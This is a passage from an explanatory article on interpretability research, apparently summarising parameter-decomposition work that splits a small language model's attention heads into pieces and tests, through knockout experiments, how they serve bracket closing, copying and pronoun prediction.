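The head therefore performs two functions, using the same query piece with different key pieces. Several other heads also take part in both functions. When Bushnaq and colleagues knocked out the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attended strongly to them. The evidence for the boundary function is weaker because it comes mainly from calculating how much its query and key pieces contribute together to attention scores.

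This only partly separates the three running tasks. Copying requires information about previous tokens, but so do many other tasks. The analysis doesn't identify a piece for completing words. Earlier parameter decomposition work did find induction heads, but in a toy model. The procedure for grouping pieces into larger mechanisms is also limited to pieces that the model needs at the same position, so it could miss the connection between an induction head's query and key.

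Bracket closing also uses more than the punctuation piece. Given `< u , v`, the model should continue with `>`. The second layer carries information from `<` to `v` using the general query piece and both key pieces. Specialization is clearer in the value pieces, which determine what the layer moves. Of the eight needed at `<`, three respond mainly to angle brackets, while others respond to delimiters more generally.

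Knocking out the second layer's attention output pieces at `v` lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015. Doing the same in the third layer lowered it to 0.02 but raised the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. The third layer's attention therefore seems especially important for choosing the type of bracket.

The pieces are a promising but not yet reliable list of the model's mechanisms. With only the needed pieces active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that ruined the output. Some pieces may still have several jobs. One responds to words associated with women but also to other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

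### Why finer units can make every task look separate

Suppose two tasks use the same ten heads, and a researcher splits each head into ten pieces. If each prompt needs one piece from each head, chosen at random, two prompts will share one piece on average, for an overlap of about 0.05. The overlap would be just as low between two bracket prompts as between a bracket prompt and a copying prompt.

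A method could invent a new piece for every text, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such pieces could reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without revealing how the model works. Their search for damaging combinations guards against this, because a piece invented for one text would usually disrupt others. When they made eight times as many pieces available, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are trained to imitate MLP blocks with a larger set of features, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

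Comparing circuits can be misleading if they leave out too much, even when their pieces are well chosen. The researchers traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". They first looked for small circuits that worked with every other piece turned off, then for larger ones that also kept working under damaging combinations of the other pieces.

| Type of circuit | Pieces for "her" | Pieces for "his" | Shared pieces | Overlap |
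|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger | 150 | 160 | 95 | 0.44 |

The small circuits suggest that the two predictions have nothing in common, although the tasks are nearly the same. The small circuit for "her" gave the right word a probability of 0.895 with everything else off, but a damaging combination of the other pieces lowered it to below 0.0005. The model's full computation therefore involves many more pieces. The larger circuits weren't fully robust either, so their overlap of 0.44 is also approximate. Comparing these larger circuits with the 158-piece circuit for closing the angle bracket would help show whether 0.44 is high or typical of any two prompts.

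Splitting a component into smaller pieces gives evidence of separate work only if the same pieces recur across prompts for one task, and recur less across prompts for different tasks. This test is hard to meet with neurons, because so few of them recur from prompt to prompt. A researcher could select pieces of one head using half the bracket-closing prompts and check that the model needs them on the other half. She could then knock out those pieces during bracket closing, word completion and copying. If this damages only bracket closing, while knocking out the whole head damages all three tasks, the head probably does something for brackets that it doesn't do for the other two.
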